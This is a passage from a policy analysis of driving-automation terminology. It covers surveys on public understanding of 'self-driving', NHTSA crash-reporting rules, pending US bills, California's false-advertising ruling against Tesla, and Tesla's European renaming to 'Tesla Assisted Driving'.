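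Renaming a system would therefore probably have little effect on someone who has used it every day for a year. It could have more effect on a buyer or a first-time user, who knows little else about the system. A plain name is worth having, but it is a poor substitute for a system that detects when its driver has stopped watching.

### What people take "self-driving" to mean

A survey by JD Power, a consumer research company, with an MIT consortium and PAVE is often cited as a sign of public confusion. It asked people to choose among seven descriptions of a "fully automated self-driving vehicle" (JD Power, 2021). Only 37% picked one of the two that JD Power counted as correct, which matched Levels 4 and 5, while 55% chose descriptions of driver assistance. Among people who claimed to know more, only 32% answered correctly (The Detroit Bureau, 2021).

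Koopman called JD Power's question "a nonsense question" in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. JD Power graded the answers by J3016, which discourages the term "self-driving" and rules out calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated". By that standard, one of the two answers JD Power counted as correct was wrong.

Koopman is right about the grading, but he goes too far in calling the results essentially meaningless. The survey still showed how people understood an everyday phrase, and more than half thought it described a car that a human helps to drive.

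That finding supports one of Wolf's claims more than the other. Someone who thinks "self-driving" means driver assistance has less reason to stop watching the road when a carmaker uses the word. But the same person might well blame cars like Waymo's for a crash involving driver assistance.

Understanding has since improved. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. Over the same two years, the company's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100. If confusion had been a major cause of distrust, confidence would probably have risen, although other events could have offset the increase.

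### Whether driver-assistance crashes reduce trust in driverless cars

Andringa made the strongest version of Wolf's second claim. She said, without offering data, that trust in autonomous vehicles "erodes just a little bit more" every time someone misreports a Level 2 crash as an autonomous vehicle crash.

The most direct test among the available polls found no drop in trust after people heard about Tesla's crashes. In 2021, Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted autonomous vehicles, before and after telling them about the crashes and the federal investigation into Autopilot. According to a passage quoted in Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*, the share who trusted the vehicles rose by one point, within the margin of error, and the share who lacked trust did not change. However, many respondents may already have known about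 the crashes, and people tend to stick to an answer they have just given. The poll also can't detect a loss of trust that builds up over years of headlines.

Polls taken around real crashes show small or ambiguous changes. Fortune (2016) reported that the consultancy AlixPartners found interest in self-driving had dropped by about three points after news of the first Autopilot death in 2016, while Boston Consulting Group found no significant change over the year.

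A larger shift came in 2018. AAA's surveys had shown the share of US drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car falling from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). By May 2018 it was back up to 73% (F&I Magazine, 2018). The fatal Uber crash and a fatal Autopilot crash in California had both happened that March. The public was at least partly reacting to an autonomous vehicle's own failure, which no change of terminology would have prevented.

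Between 2019 and 2025, drivers also grew more trusting of lower levels of automation, such as Level 2, and came to see them as safer (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026). If publicity about Autopilot crashes hurt the reputation of driver assistance in those years, something else more than offset the harm. It would be odd, though not impossible, for that publicity to hurt the reputation of autonomous driving more.

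Experiments on blame give the claim some indirect support. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared simulated accidents that differed only in whether a human or an autonomous vehicle was driving. In five of six scenarios, people blamed the autonomous vehicle more and trusted it less. In the sixth, the pattern reversed. So blame and trust can depend on whether people think a human or a machine was driving, which a headline can misreport. The experiment did not test whether blame for one company's driver assistance spreads to another company's robotaxi. A direct test would give people the same Level 2 crash story with either "self-driving" or "driver-assist" in the headline, then ask whether they would ride in a Waymo.

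### AVIA's robotaxi figures

AVIA emphasizes exposure to autonomous vehicles as the way to build trust in them. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2025) told a House subcommittee that 77% of people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were comfortable with testing on public roads, compared with 35% of non-riders in the same cities and 21% nationally. He concluded that exposure can overcome initial skepticism.

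The figures come from an August 2024 JD Power survey of 773 people in five robotaxi cities and 3,000 nationwide. According to JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), non-riders in those cities had to have seen a robotaxi operating in their community to qualify, so they were not a cross-section of the cities' residents.

People who already trust the technology are also more likely to choose to ride. JD Power itself described riders as "new-tech adopters" in *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023). Researchers at UC San Diego found that people with more education, higher incomes or more awareness of automated vehicles tended to be more willing to ride in one. Some of the 42-point gap between riders and non-riders must therefore have existed before the riders' first trip. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride would show how much of the gap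 was already there.

Farrah's written testimony lists JD Power among AVIA's members, in a footnote on its first page of text, but does not mention the connection where it cites the survey. The senators and representatives who hear these figures should know that they come from an AVIA member, although membership does not prove bias and JD Power has published results that are awkward for the industry, including the stalled confidence index. The figures also do not show whether Tesla's crashes lowered anyone's trust.

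## How regulators and lawmakers have treated the names

The distinction is useful to regulators even if names have little effect on drivers. In June 2021, three months before Wolf complained to TechCrunch, the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, with different rules for each. US officials have been slower to regulate what companies call their products.

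### Two sets of crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order applies only to the companies it names (106 in May 2026), not to car owners. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It uses the J3016 definitions and requires reports of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 systems. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handoff between car and driver and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the car is driving.

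| Worst result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |
| Smaller damage, and the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report the following month |
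| Smaller damage, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

If a Tesla on FSD (Supervised) and a Waymo each scrape a parked car and do $600 of damage, Waymo has to report the crash and Tesla does not. If both cars instead need a tow truck, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, Waymo has to report within five days and Tesla still does not have to report. NHTSA justifies the difference by saying that an automated driving system does all of the driving without a driver's involvement.

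The order also counts a prototype as an ADS if its makers intend it as one, whether or not a safety operator is in the car. That closes part of what Koopman calls the Level 2 loophole, and it would make a crash like Uber's in 2018 an ADS crash. But companies still declare their own intent, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that under earlier versions they sometimes filed Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2.

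NHTSA has amended the order three times. The April 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for the worst crashes from one day to five. It also added the property-damage threshold for ADS, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. The threshold excludes many incidents in which another car hit a stationary ADS vehicle, so a fall in ADS reports after June 2025 would not by itself mean fewer crashes.

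Crash-report totals cannot show which technology is safer. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes and 3,704 Level 2 reports a year. Nearly half of the ADS crashes would require only a monthly report, which Level 2 manufacturers never have to file. Excluding those crashes leaves about 2,810 for ADS, compared with 3,704 Level 2 reports. The ADS figure still includes tow-aways, neither figure accounts for miles driven, and companies do not have to report mileage or fleet size. NHTSA calls the reporting order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards.

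Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes. Automated driving systems tend to record and transmit detailed data. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer that receives little remote data may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. A carmaker with good telemetry can therefore seem to have more crashes than a rival that hears about fewer of its own, so comparisons between Level 2 brands are also unreliable.

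When NHTSA sought to renew the reporting requirement in 2026, one commenter asked it to drop Level 2 systems from the requirement. NHTSA refused because reports on these systems had informed many investigations. Another commenter raised misleading marketing of driver assistance, which the agency said was outside the scope of the proceeding. AVIA filed none of the fourteen comments.

### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

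Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) in the House on February 5, 2026, the day after AVIA and Tesla testified to the Senate. AVIA supports many of the bill's ideas. Like NHTSA's order, the bill limits the term "automated driving system" to Levels 3, 4 and 5 as J3016 defined them in April 2021. If SAE revised those definitions, NHTSA would have 120 days to decide whether to adopt the changes. If it declined, the 2021 wording would stay in force.

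Before selling an ADS, a manufacturer would need a *safety case*, a set of claims backed by argument and evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A Level 3 system would have to make clear when the human is the fallback and give that person enough time to take over safely. A Level 4 or 5 system would have to be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself.

The bill's main category therefore includes the Level 3 cars that AVIA leaves out of "autonomous vehicle". Its narrower term, "ADS-dedicated vehicle", covers only vehicles designed for a Level 4 or 5 system to do all the driving in normal operation. That is closer to AVIA's usage, but AVIA also counts Level 4 cars that a person can choose to drive.

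The bill doesn't require a safety case for Level 2 systems, a gap Brooks objected to in the draft. A manufacturer would have to produce a safety case for a Level 3 feature that works only in freeway traffic jams, but not for FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system that handles city intersections.

The bill would also move ADS crash reporting from the Standing General Order to a new national repository. Manufacturers would get at least 30 days to report a crash, and they would not have to report crashes that caused only property damage unless a vehicle needed towing. In return, they would report the miles their systems drove every quarter for five years. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for automated driving, but they would still lack the mileage data to do so for Level 2.

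Level 2 reporting would continue under NHTSA's order, which requires reports for three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Until it does, the reports that Brooks and other critics of driver assistance rely on have a weaker legal basis than the ADS reports would have under the bill.

The bill would stop states from banning an automated driving system (ADS) that has a safety case, but it would preserve their general consumer protection laws. States could still bring a case like California's against Tesla, which concerned driver assistance rather than an ADS.

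### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses both carmakers and dealers, so it could threaten Tesla's right to sell cars in the state. TimesLIVE (2024) dates the DMV's accusation to July 2022, but the department's own releases say it filed accusations in November 2023.

The case concerned marketing that Tesla had published since May 2021, mainly on its website. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and wrote that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV alleged that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran, and still could not.

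At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to its many disclosures that drivers must actively supervise the features. They also argued that "capabilities" referred to what the cars could do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). WardsAuto reported that Tesla called the term "self-driving" "aspirational" and said that an order to stop using the names would violate its right to free speech. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla also said that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them.

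The disclosures are Tesla's best argument, because an owner who reads them learns what the system requires. But the AutonoDrive drivers in the AAA Foundation's Cadillac experiment also received accurate safety information and still overestimated the system. The argument about future capability is harder to reconcile with the sentence about trips, which describes what the system "is designed" to do. What the DMV knew in 2016 has little bearing on what a buyer understood in 2021. The free-speech defense depends on the other arguments, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

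Administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, Cox issued a proposed decision in November finding that both names were misleading and broke state law. According to Electrek, the ruling placed Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days each. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". If Tesla failed to do so, the DMV would suspend its dealer license for 30 days, during which it couldn't sell cars in the state.

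Tesla complied, and the California DMV announced on February 17, 2026, that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). According to Carscoops (2026), Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature throughout the US and Canada. It had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations, and the department accepted that change.

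Oddly, "Autopilot" is gone, while "Full Self-Driving", which suggests more automation, remains with a qualifier in parentheses. The qualifier tells buyers that somebody has to supervise, and a regulator could reasonably decide that this corrects the false claim. But it would not satisfy AVIA's rule that a Level 2 system should be called "driver assistance" whatever its brand name.

In a complaint dated February 13, Tesla asked the Superior Court of California to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla says the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser and disputes that the department proved its case about consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The IIHS survey of system names gives the DMV some support on that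 point, but it measured what people inferred from the names alone, without Tesla's disclosures.

Tesla customers in California have separately sued the company over its self-driving claims. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers then asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising. The appeals court's ruling concerned whether customers can sue together, so it does not contradict the DMV's finding that the names were misleading.

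### Laws written for product names

California also has a statute on such names, SB 1398, which legislators passed in 2022. It bars carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial-automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous, and it requires them to give buyers a notice explaining what the feature can and cannot do. The law took effect in 2023, so it did not yet apply when Tesla published the 2021 marketing that the DMV's case began with.

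In Congress, Representative Kim Schrier introduced a bill for a similar national rule, the *Know Before You Drive Act* (H.R. 7377), on February 4, 2026. It would bar manufacturers from making claims that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that a partially automated system is an automated driving system (ADS), can function as one, or can do more than it can. The bill's definition of partial automation matches Level 2.

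A reasonable-person test is based on the likely effect of a claim, so it could cover a misleading video or slogan as well as a name. But people could still dispute whether a particular name is legal. Critics of "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" could argue that "Full Self-Driving" describes an ADS, and Tesla could answer that no reasonable person would expect to supervise an ADS. The test applies only to manufacturers, so a journalist who called a Level 2 Tesla "self-driving" would break AVIA's rule but not the law.

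The bill's disclosure rules are more specific:

- At the first sale, the buyer would get a clear notice of the system's features, its limits and the parts of driving that remain the driver's job, including supervision.
- When a software update materially changed how the system drives, the manufacturer would have to explain each change in its abilities and limits.
- The new-car label would state which driving tasks the system performs, whether the driver has to supervise, where or when it does not work, and any annual fee for an ADS.

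The update rule matters most for a product like FSD, because a notice given at purchase can be out of date a few months later. The label would also cover ADS cars and could use plain language or icons, which is close to what Wendling expected for the SAE levels. These notices would inform buyers better than a change of name alone, but they would be less helpful to long-time owners or people who borrow the car.

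Under the bill, NHTSA could enforce the rules with civil penalties, and the Federal Trade Commission could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could sue in federal court for an injunction, damages or restitution, though not over the same violation while a federal suit against that company was pending. The bill would involve NHTSA in regulating marketing, a subject the agency had kept out of its crash-reporting proceeding.

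Farrah testified to the Senate on the day Schrier introduced the bill but did not recommend any rule on names, so the testimony does not show whether AVIA would support or oppose one. Both House bills went to the Energy and Commerce Committee when they were introduced.

### "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe

European governments had more leverage over Tesla's choice of name because the company needed their approval to offer the system. The Netherlands gave FSD (Supervised) preliminary approval in April 2026 and asked for approval across the European Union (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). Nearly a dozen other countries followed with national approvals. The EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles discussed the request at two meetings without voting on it.

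In October 2026, after German objections, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Pressure from France, Germany and other countries also led it to tighten driver monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The company also reduced how far drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. Those two changes probably matter more for safety than the name, because drivers come to rely on systems that work well.

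The committee is due to vote on December 15. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would also cancel the national approvals. Most of the countries that have approved the system so far are small, so France's December 4 announcement that it would vote in favor was important. The European Commission still wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

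"Tesla Assisted Driving" comes close to the wording AVIA asks for, but the pressure for it came from European governments. The old name still appears in public discussion. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, included "formerly Tesla FSD" in the title of its *Q&A* (2026) on the vote.

In the US, Tesla still sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Comparing European drivers' behavior before and after the name change would not isolate the effect of the name, because Tesla also changed the driver monitoring and the speed settings.
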